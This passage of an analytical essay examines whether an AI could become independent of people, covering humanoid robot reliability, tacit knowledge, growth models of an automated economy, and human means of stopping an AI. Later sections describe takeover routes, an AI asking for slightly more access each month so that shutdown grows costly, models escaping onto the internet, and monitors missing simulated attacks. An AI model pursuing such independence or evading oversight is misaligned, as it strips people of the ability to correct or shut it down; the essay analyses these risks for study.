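The price is out of date. Binder reports that the Chinese firm Unitree sells its G1, a child-sized humanoid, for about $13,500. Batteries have improved less. They last about 90 minutes to five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026).

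Robot makers have published several endurance tests, but none gives the average hours between failures, which is the number that matters most. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that the American company Figure had its Figure 03 robot walk on a treadmill for nine days. The robot took 1.2 million steps and covered 348 miles, averaging 1.6 miles an hour, about half a person's usual walking speed. It drew its power from a cable. The test provides good evidence about the durability of the robot's legs but none about its hands, which are more delicate.

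Factory trials are closer to real work. Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts at its car factory for a full eight-hour shift, and *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that their success rate rose from 90.2 per cent in March to 98 per cent by July. Neely adds that Xiaomi declined to say how many parts they sorted. On Mercedes production lines in Germany and Hungary, humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with 96 per cent success, but 易 notes that Google did not disclose how long they ran or how often a person took over. At the convenience store, two of six robots failed in an estimated 96 to 144 hours of combined work, which gives a crude estimate of one failure every two or three days of combined work. Neither robot seems to have broken down mechanically, and six robots are far too few for a reliable rate.

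Durability directly affects cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work, or 1,000 hours. The robot has to last that long without expensive repairs and work as fast as the person it replaces. Factory robots were still slower than humans in August 2026, judging by the title of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). At half a worker's speed, a robot would need 2,000 hours to pay for itself, and electricity, computing and supervision would add to that.

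But an AI seeking independence would not have to make a profit. Suppose every robot in its fleet broke down once a week and took another robot eight hours to fix. Repairs would take up only about 5 per cent of the fleet's time. A company might refuse to buy such robots, but an AI could use them as long as they could do the repairs and get the parts. Lee accepts that an AI needing only a thousand robots could use ones that broke once a week and keep repairing or replacing them.

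*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) expresses the general condition mathematically. A population of robots can grow through its own labour only if the robots make new ones faster than the old ones wear out. A robot that lasts five years must therefore contribute, on average, the work of making more than one robot in that time, and one that lasts six months must do so ten times as fast. Zaccone and colleagues had no production data to estimate how much humanoids could contribute, because humanoids do not yet make other humanoids in meaningful numbers.

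### Specialised machines and the last one per cent

Lee doubts that general-purpose robots will take over most jobs, even if they become good. For most tasks, he says, a simpler machine can already do 90 per cent of the work more cheaply and reliably, and a person can do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to the machine. He expects firms to raise the machine's share to 95 or 99 per cent, keep the person, and expand production. People and robots would then depend on each other for a long time.

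In heavy industry today, machines mostly do the routine work and people maintain and repair them. In modern chip factories, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines and staff rarely touch them, but engineers still maintain the machines. Driverless trucks have hauled iron ore in Australia for more than a decade, and mechanics still repair them. Many wind, solar and hydroelectric plants run with nobody on site until something breaks. FANUC, a Japanese company, has used robots to build other robots for more than twenty years, in factories that can run unattended for weeks, but it still relies on people and outside suppliers for the rest. Neither debater had a figure for how much of the physical work in these industries people still do. Cotra said somebody should find out, starting with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

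The work left for people is mostly repair, which is also the work AI would most need robots to do if people were gone. Humanoids are only beginning to approach it. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 demonstrated an inspection of a power facility at a conference in Beijing in August 2026. Finding faults is useful, but fixing them is harder than finding them.

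Shipment figures give some support to both debaters. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) gives Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as more than 38,000. IDC (2026), another market research firm, counted just over 18,000 in all of 2025. Nobody has an exact number, and estimates for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites figures from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, and the report that Tao and Zhang cover claims over 40,000 for China. By any count, Chinese firms make nearly all humanoids.

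Few of these robots do industrial work. More than 60 per cent of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Counterpoint Research put manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics at 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Factories install roughly half a million conventional robot arms a year. In the third quarter, according to Eastmoney, most of the growth in humanoids came from parks, shops and other public places.

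Cotra argues that a self-sufficient AI would need robots that can take on new tasks, though not necessarily humanoids, because specialised machines can't cover everything from mining to unforeseen problems. Binder thinks that machines will not stay at human workstations. An engineer can bolt a drill to a robot's arm, so the robot does not need to grip the handle and pull the trigger. Redesigning the work in this way would remove many of the small jobs that Lee expects people to keep, at least in new factories. It would remove fewer of the jobs that involve cables and pipes already running through crawl spaces.

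In Lee's scenario, AI would also depend on more people than one might expect from the small share of work left to them. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work and output then grew a hundredfold, the remaining 1 per cent would need as many people as all the work did before. This may be why he expects a highly automated society to need tens of millions of people.

### What nobody has written down

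Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it is quite possible that the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this is in no textbook. Such unwritten practical knowledge is called tacit knowledge. Lee believes there are similar cases throughout the economy.

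Perfect robots would answer the objections about hands and batteries, but not this one. Chip companies take it seriously in their planning. When TSMC opened a factory in Arizona, it sent American engineers to Taiwan for training and brought experienced Taiwanese workers to the United States, even though it had designed the factory and owned all the documents.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the tacit knowledge because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable, so AI will have that knowledge before anyone disappears. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

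Lee questioned whether automating a chip factory would be so profitable. Replacing the staff would save their salaries, but he doubted that it would make the factory run much faster, since machines probably already do the routine work. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Collier added that whenever Americans discuss making chips at home, they bring up the lack of trained people. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable and that firms will push in this direction, but he was unsure whether the workers' know-how could be captured. Sidewalk robots are a poor guide to what will happen in chip factories, because delivering lunch slightly more cheaply offered little profit.

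AI may capture it as a by-product of directing human workers. Clark suggests that a rogue AI might pay people to wear gloves like Tactus and do tasks for it under live guidance, which would also supply it with training data. An honest employer could do the same for commercial reasons. Physical Intelligence already trains robots partly by having a person talk them through a job, after which the model learns to do it alone. The workers with cameras and earpieces in Cotra's intermediate stage would therefore be teaching their replacements, and their bargaining position would weaken the longer they worked.

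Even a very intelligent AI would need time to learn by trial and error. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to pass through a factory, so an AI that changed an early step might wait that long to see the full effect. It could test single steps faster and run many experiments at once, and good simulations would reduce the number it needed. An AI much better than people at this work probably wouldn't need decades, but it could not finish in a week. The delay would matter a great deal if people vanished suddenly, but much less if AI had already been running the factories beside them for years.

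### Routes that need no humanoids

The most ordinary alternative is to adapt the surroundings to the robot. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder expects an automated economy to rely on robot arms in factories, self-driving excavators and cranes, and wheeled manipulators. None of this requires new science, but it does mean rebuilding a lot of equipment, and people would have to do much of the early work.

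Cotra also takes seriously a far more radical route, in which very intelligent AI systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research and end up with small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January essay, she imagined that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines like bacteria, which would reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would not need the long supply chain, since each would contain its own factory.

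Microscopic machines that reproduce themselves are possible, since bacteria gather their own materials, repair themselves and copy themselves, in some species in about twenty minutes. But bacteria run nothing resembling an AI model, and no one has built even an ordinary bacterium from scratch. To make the first cell with a synthetic genome, in 2010, researchers had to put the genome into an existing cell. A microscopic machine that reproduced and also did useful computation or construction would require several further inventions, and there is no trend to extrapolate.

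Lee thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find some such route, but that it might take decades of work in a new field. He compares robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some respects, though nobody knows how to build one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Healing may be similarly hard to build into robots. The comparison is also worrying, because aeroplanes became useful without landing on branches, and robots might become useful without healing. Cotra claims only that it is hard to show that the probability of the radical route is very low, because it depends on how fast an AI far more intelligent than any person could invent new technology. She and Lee disagree about this too.

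### What would change their minds

Collier asked both debaters what they would look for over the next two to three years. Less than a year later, some evidence is already available.

| What to watch | Who named it | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better general-purpose robot models | Cotra | Yes: large gains on some tasks, and some success on new ones |
| Better robot hands | Cotra | Unclear: results have improved, but mostly through software |
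| Many more humanoids | Both | Yes: shipments nearly quadrupled in a year |
| Cheaper robots that are easier to repair | Lee | Small humanoids are cheap; makers' tests say little about repair |
| Humanoids taking a growing share of jobs | Lee | Barely: about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in six months |
| Robots taking over more of the work behind AI chips and power | Cotra | Trials and demonstrations, with no overall measurement |

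Cotra said that a complete stall in general-purpose robotics would make her expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later. That has not happened. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That rise has begun, but he was thinking of robots that employers could use in one job after another, and a robot that performs tea ceremonies in a theme park replaces very few of the people who keep AI running. His test will be more informative once factories are buying humanoids by the hundred thousand, or have tried them and returned to fixed robotic arms.

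## How fast an economy without workers could grow

If robots could do all the physical work that AI depends on, they could also build more robots, along with the mines, factories and power plants that robot-building requires. Because each robot could help make others, output might grow far faster than it ever has. Writers on AI call this an industrial explosion. Its speed would affect how long AI would still need people after machines became able to replace them.

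### Why workers set the pace

A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains little from ten more lathes, since nobody is free to run them. Much the same is true of a country that can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Binder points out that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

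If machines could do all the work, an economy could produce new workers along with new equipment. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models of this situation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate even if machines did no research. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research alone might not cause it.

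A one-line formula shows roughly how fast such an economy could grow:

g = s × (y − δ)

Here y is the value that a dollar's worth of equipment produces in a year, δ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year, and s is the share of the remaining output that goes into new equipment. This drastically simplifies the economy by treating it as if it made a single product, with no building delays or scarce materials. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, supplies a suitable figure for y. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so y is about 0.48. The table assumes that a tenth of the equipment wears out each year.

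| Share of remaining output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| Half | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| A tenth | 0.04 | 18 years |

The share of output that is reinvested accounts for most of the difference between today's growth and explosive growth. That share could rise in an economy without workers because new factories would no longer stand empty for lack of staff. Running equipment for more hours would also speed up growth. If the same equipment ran for twice as many hours without wearing out faster, and all the remaining output went into new equipment, the doubling time would fall to about ten months.

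The formula assumes that doubling the equipment doubles the output. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that if output rises even slightly less than in proportion, growth must eventually slow. He is right, but the size of the shortfall matters more than whether there is one, because a small shortfall can leave the slowdown a long way off. Suppose each doubling of equipment raised output by 93 per cent. After the stock of equipment had grown a thousandfold, a dollar's worth of it would still produce about 70 per cent as much as at the start. If each doubling raised output by only 62 per cent, a dollar's worth would produce about an eighth as much, and explosive growth would have ended long before then.

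### Guided workers, robot factories and tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages, though they call their note rough and say they are less confident in it than in their other work. The first resembles Cotra's intermediate stage, in which AI directs human workers. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, better-run firms would triple output a further time, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce.

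That estimate looks high. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones. Binder's own calculations use official American statistics, in which a factory near the top of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average factory. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he attributes only about a third of the gap between the best and worst factories to management and other things that AI could supply. The new manual workers would also need tools and machines. But even a twofold or threefold rise would be enormous, and AI could achieve it without any robots, though it would still depend on people to do all the physical work.

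In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One starts from the manufacturing figures above, which suggest about two years. They assume AI management would shorten this to a year or less, partly because machines can work through the night.

The other is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the robot factory already exists and that its cost can be spread over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, each new factory would have to earn back its cost in about a year. Allowing for this raises the estimate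 to between one and two years, and replacing human designers and managers with cheap AI shortens it to about one. The note gives the initial doubling time as about a year in one place and a few years in another. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster, because products usually get cheaper as producers gain experience. In studies of past industries, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For the economy as a whole, the figure is about three. If robots cost half as much to make, a given stock of robots can make twice as many new ones in a year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

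Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the next three nine months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take a little over five years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. No number of doublings would take more than six years, so the pattern must eventually break. The authors accept that one part of the supply chain with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

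The last stage is nanotechnology, the microscopic machines that Cotra also considered. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed. They estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, each using as much energy as a human body. Flies show that something with a brain can reproduce in days, but they eat food that other organisms have made, while an economy would also have to build its own power supply. This stage therefore has much weaker support than the one before it.

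### A growth rate from 400 industries

Looking at a single product can't reveal bottlenecks. An economy that made plenty of robots but too little steel would stall, even if its average looked good. Binder tries to account for this with American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

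Binder combines the tables with a theorem by von Neumann about the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if nobody consumes anything. In symbols:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

The list x gives the output of each industry. A·x is the material that industries use up in production, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and g·B·x is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. The maximum rate requires a particular mix of industries, with a large share of machinery, metals and construction and a small share of restaurants. With only one industry, the equation reduces to the earlier formula when everything is reinvested.

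*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a more technical version of the calculation from earlier in 2026, shows how the answer changes as Binder adds complications. It uses 398 industries, and in its main case a robot body costs $30,000.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories working today's hours | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computers at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
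| The same, with factories working emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with building delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

In his popular article, Binder rounds the doubling time to about a year, or 20 months if half the output is reinvested. Data from other rich countries give similar rates. These rates don't depend on new inventions. He thinks that redesigning production for robots, with no offices and cheaper machines that wear out sooner, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

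The calculation is stronger than the one-product formula, but it has two gaps that matter here. The first is the cost of AI. Binder assumes that replacing a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would let one server do the work of more than a hundred people. When he makes robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy still doubles in just over two years. But plausible values for the estimate he relies on span four orders of magnitude, so the true cost could be well outside the range he tested. He agrees that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expects such costs to fall quickly.

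The other gap is chips. One reader on LessWrong suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that spending more could compensate for long delays. He conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. A table of 398 industries can't show that one crucial supplier is missing, which is the same problem as measuring closure by weight.

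The annual doubling would also not begin at once, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few of the machines that make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models this change, starting when AI can do every job and keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity is slowest, because the power industry is already large and new plants need a lot of equipment. If factories work today's hours, the first doubling of electricity takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. If they work emergency hours, the first takes 2.4 years, but realistic building delays raise that to about four.

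In this model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories work emergency hours. Manufacturers shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. The model assumes that the problems of hands, repairs and tacit knowledge have already been solved, so it estimates how fast growth would then be, not when it would begin. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

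### When robots make more than they lose

Binder's economy starts with robots that can do everything. Zaccone and colleagues ask how good robots must be at making robots before their numbers can grow through their own work. Their condition is:

(r/δ) × exp(K × a) > 1

The number r is how many new robots each existing robot contributes per year, counting its share of all the mining, transport and assembly. The number δ is the fraction of robots that wear out or become obsolete each year, so δ is 0.2 if robots last five years on average. The stock of robots, a, is measured in billions, and K describes whether each robot becomes more or less productive as the number of robots grows.

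If K is zero, the exponential term equals 1 and only r/δ matters. If each robot contributes a tenth of a new robot a year and lasts five years, r/δ is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. Each robot makes half a replacement in its lifetime, so the population dies out unless people keep adding to it. If each contributes 0.3 a year instead, r/δ is 1.5 and the population grows by itself.

An economy that crosses the threshold can still grow slowly. In the second case, the robot population grows at a rate of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a year and takes about seven years to double. To double every year with the same lifespan, each robot would have to contribute almost 0.9 of a new one annually. Explosive growth would therefore take about three times the productivity of slow growth, and nobody has measured r for any real robot.

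With other values of K, the growth rate depends on the size of the robot population. If r/δ is 0.8 and K is 0.5, people would have to build the stock up to about 450 million robots before it could sustain itself, after which its growth would accelerate. If r/δ is 1.5 and K is −0.5, perhaps because the best mines run out, the population grows to about 800 million and stops, so a self-sustaining population doesn't necessarily grow explosively.

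Zaccone and colleagues separate this threshold from the date when robots outnumber people. Factories run by people could in principle make ten billion robots that never build anything, while a much smaller number of robots could sustain their own production. Extending a market forecast of a billion humanoids in 2050, the researchers get about four billion in 2100, less than half the projected human population. They also distinguish both events from economic dominance, which depends on how much useful work each robot does. The production threshold matters most for independence, but it is too lenient a test because r combines mining, energy, chips and assembly into a single number. The researchers note that full autonomy would require robots to sustain every one of those supply chains without people.

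### Paying for machines without workers' savings

Workers' savings also help fund automation. Workers put money into banks and pension funds, which lend it to firms or buy their shares, and firms use it to buy machines. If automation cut wages faster than profits replaced the lost savings, it could run short of investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when that danger ends. They call this point "automation breakaway", and the economy reaches it when savings from the income of machines and AI are enough to maintain the automated system and keep extending it.

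Suppose an economy earns 100 a year, of which 40 goes to workers, 35 to owners of equipment and 25 to owners of AI that does human jobs. The owners save 30 per cent of their 60, which is 18, but continued automation costs 20, so the other 2 must come from workers. Now suppose AI takes over more jobs but does them badly, so that total income falls to 98 while the owners' share rises to 70. The owners now save 21, which is enough to fund the automation without workers, even though the economy has shrunk.

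Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen even while some work still needs people. Whether workers become poorer is a separate question in their model. More AI raises labour income if AI is a poor substitute for human labour and lowers it if AI is a good one. Near full automation, total wages can shrink because few jobs are left, while the average wage in those jobs holds steady or rises.

The model contains no estimate of how close any real economy is to breakaway. It also assumes that people save a fixed share of each kind of income, and savings behaviour can change the results a great deal. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that the two growth rates in its headline come from a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and differ only in how saving responds to automation. Breakaway would free investors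 from workers, but it wouldn't by itself make AI independent of investors, because the machines' income would still belong to whoever owned the machines.

### Jobs that resist automation

Every estimate so far assumes that machines can do all the work, or all of it that matters for growth. Binder argues that a few exceptions would make little difference, because workers who lost other jobs could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, that growth would take between four and five years, and engineers could use that time to automate the last tasks.

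The arithmetic is right if any displaced worker can do the remaining task. A former accountant might guide a robot through a crawl space after a week's training, but he couldn't take over from one of the Taiwanese engineers who know what a particular machine needs. If only a few thousand specialists can do the last tasks, the economy will reach the limit long before it has grown twentyfold. Growth will then slow to the pace at which more specialists can be trained or their tasks automated.

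According to Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full*, when machines take over some steps of a complicated task, demand for people to do the remaining steps rises, and the scarcity of human work holds back the whole economy. When machines take over the last step, demand for people falls. So the bargaining power of the remaining workers could increase for years and then vanish. If judged by wages or employment in, say, chip-making, people's leverage might look strongest shortly before it ended.

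Some tasks might never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical tasks that are essential, meaning that output can't keep growing without enough of them. If automating such a task takes a lot of computing power, people may keep doing it for as long as computing power is limited. If no amount of computing power can automate it, people keep doing it forever. No one has identified a job in mining, manufacturing or energy that is clearly impossible to automate. Binder's economy can expand without babysitters or singers, so it doesn't need to automate their work.

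### Slow adoption

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a different reason to expect slow change. He argues that AI has to learn to handle unusual situations, and that much of this learning has to take place on the job in real organisations. Mistakes there have serious consequences, and people are reluctant to be test subjects. As AI takes over some tasks, jobs also shift towards the things it can't yet do. He therefore expects companies run entirely by AI to emerge gradually over decades, whatever happens inside AI laboratories.

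Cotra replies that Narayanan is asking when the last job will be automated, which depends on the most cautious fields, such as medicine and law, while she is asking where the first explosive consequences will appear. She argues that people who use AI to do harm won't wait for regulators or customers. She also worries that companies will train AI mostly on simulations and their own internal work, and then release a system flexible enough to handle everything else. Narayanan agrees that if skills learned in games or simulations carried over well to messy real tasks, this would count strongly against his view.

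The evidence since then is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 has handled some robot tasks it was not trained on, but leading models' profits in simulated businesses have not yet carried over to real ones.

How soon an AI could become self-sufficient would depend on the slowest industry to automate in its own supply chain, not on the first or last to automate in the whole economy. It could do without automated doctors, but it would need automated miners, electricians and chip engineers. Its supply chain includes chipmakers, which have strong reasons to automate quickly, but also electricity companies, which are cautious and heavily regulated.

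Binder thinks that slow adoption would delay explosive growth by a few years at most. He compares the arrival of capable AI to the arrival of skilled workers, whom firms can put to use faster than a new kind of machine. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reject that comparison. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, and they agree that standard growth theory does not rule out an economy that doubles every year. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that explosive growth requires fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on what machines make, buyers for the output, no AI-driven cyber disasters that destroy wealth, and an explosion in technology. They have bet that American output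 per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are estimating different quantities. Binder estimates physical output after full automation and doesn't convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), because prices would change drastically. Moll and Imas are talking about GDP by particular dates. If full automation arrived in 2045, they could win their bet and Binder could still be right about the doubling time. An automated industrial sector that began small could also double every year for several years before it raised a large country's GDP by much.

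### Delays, energy and rules

A factory earns nothing while it is under construction, and the faster an economy grows, the more that delay costs. *Part 3* of Binder's series illustrates this with a one-product economy in which new equipment enters service only after a delay of τ years. If equipment could produce its own value at the rate h without any delay, the actual growth rate is the solution of:

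g = h × exp(−g × τ)

With h at 0.8 and no delay, the economy doubles in about ten months. A six-month delay raises the doubling time to 14 months, and a two-year delay raises it to 22. Making the equipment twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a two-year delay it only cuts it to about 15 months. Binder points out that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and that the average delay is about half the construction time because most materials arrive after work has started. A chip factory that takes three to five years to build would be a much bigger obstacle, unless robots could build it much faster.

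Energy slows growth in his calculations but doesn't stop it. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. At today's costs, an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Metals are less of a problem. Copper ore mined today contains about a quarter as much copper as it did in 1900, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses and is practically inexhaustible.

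Governments could forbid the expansion, but Binder doubts that a ban would last, because the profits would be enormous and a country that refused would fall behind as its neighbours grew richer and better armed. "An automated economy could be built almost anywhere," he writes. That may be true of car factories and solar farms, but few companies can currently make advanced AI chips. A small group of governments could therefore restrict everybody else's growth, as long as they all kept to an agreement that each had a reason to break.

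### Who would buy it all

If people lose their jobs, they may not be able to afford what the robots make. Hammond argues that someone must eventually consume what an economy produces. If the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, he writes, output would exceed demand, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's ghost cities. This is one reason he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent a year.

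A reader of *Part 1* raised the same problem, asking who would buy a car every other day. Another reader compared the situation to someone landing on an alien planet and building ever larger automated factories, which would grow just as fast whether or not the local animals wanted the products. The first reader replied that he had assumed people would stay in control and would need some reason to want so many factories. An arms race or a ruler's wish to remake the world would be such a reason.

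Hammond's objection therefore applies to growth that depends on ordinary markets. It applies less to growth that a government orders, for example to supply an army, because that doesn't depend on customers. It doesn't apply at all to a misaligned AI that already controls the factories, since such an AI would build more of them for its own purposes. But an AI that still had to earn money by selling things to people would face the same shortage of customers as any other business.

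### What fast growth would mean for control

None of these models includes a struggle for power. An economy could double every year while its owners, or the voters who tax them, still decide what it produces. Binder expects that within about a decade of full automation, output will be large enough to give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American, if whoever controls the machines chooses to share it. The same machines could also make a government less dependent on its citizens, even if no AI seeks power.

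Faster growth makes a head start worth more. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including of weapons. Davidson and Hadshar add that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control, so faster building could make a takeover happen sooner. Human institutions would not speed up to match. At that doubling rate, the economy would grow sixteenfold during a president's four-year term. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

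People would have some warning, however. An autonomous sector that began at 1 per cent of the size of the rest of the economy would need almost seven doublings to match it. At one doubling a year, its growth would be visible for nearly seven years, although for the first three the sector would still be less than a tenth the size of the rest of the economy.

During those years, the sector's growth could make it more dependent on people. Like the lunar factory, a sector at 95 per cent closure would need twice as much from outside each year as it did the year before. Its human suppliers would have to expand just as fast or they would limit its growth, so their leverage would increase as the sector grew. That leverage would disappear only when the sector could make the last essential parts itself, and by then it might be the largest industrial power in the world.

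## Whether people could stop an AI that still needs them

Until an AI becomes independent, people can refuse to supply what it needs. They control electricity and chip production, they decide by law who owns a data centre or a bank account, and they can send police or soldiers to unplug the machines. If everyone used all these powers against an AI like today's, it would soon stop running. The table lists what might weaken each form of control.

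| What people control | If the AI runs at many sites | If essential services rely on it | If states and firms are rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | People must find every site | Hospitals and banks stop too | Sites in other countries stay on |
| Chip production | Works everywhere, but takes years | Little harm at first | Few countries matter, but any of them could break ranks |
| Property and banking law | Owners are harder to trace | Courts hesitate to close a vital firm | Other countries may protect the assets |
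| Police and armies | They can reach only some sites | Their own systems may need the AI | They may end up facing each other |

Cutting off the supply of new chips works best against an AI that has spread to many sites, because every site eventually needs them and only a few factories make them. Cutting off electricity works within hours, but only at sites that people know about and can reach.

Essential services cause a different problem, because a government that cut the power to stop an AI would also harm its own hospitals. It might do so anyway if the AI demanded everything at once. But if the AI asked for a little more access every month, refusing any single request would not be worth a blackout, and each request granted would make a later blackout more damaging.

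### Finding the switch and pressing it

Companies can turn off individual servers, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says that a powerful AI runs across many computers, so no single switch turns it off. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a 2023 blog post, imagines an engineer discovering that OpenAI's GPT-4 was about to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT, several services for software developers and any experimental copies, in data centres around the world. Microsoft also ran GPT-4 and would have had to shut down its own copies. Companies can make mistakes when shutting down an AI even if nothing is resisting them. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline because it was posting offensive messages, then accidentally turned it back on a week later.

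To stop an AI, people also have to notice that something is wrong. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face operated unchecked on the internet for four days. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who have to pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

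However, monitors miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only 8 in every trial. The evaluation organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Still, even a 50% chance of detection would be a large risk for an AI, provided that people acted on the alarm.

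The blog *Second Thoughts* doubts that people would shut down an AI that still needs them. Doing so would hurt its maker's shareholders, employees and customers, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster would be spread over everyone on Earth. The right decision can also look like a mistake. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, there would have been no explosion to prove that the cold was dangerous. So people put such decisions off, as the mayor of New Orleans did when he resisted ordering an evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, too late for everyone to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but came under so much pressure that he was back within a week. The blog treats his dismissal as a shutdown that worked until people reversed it.

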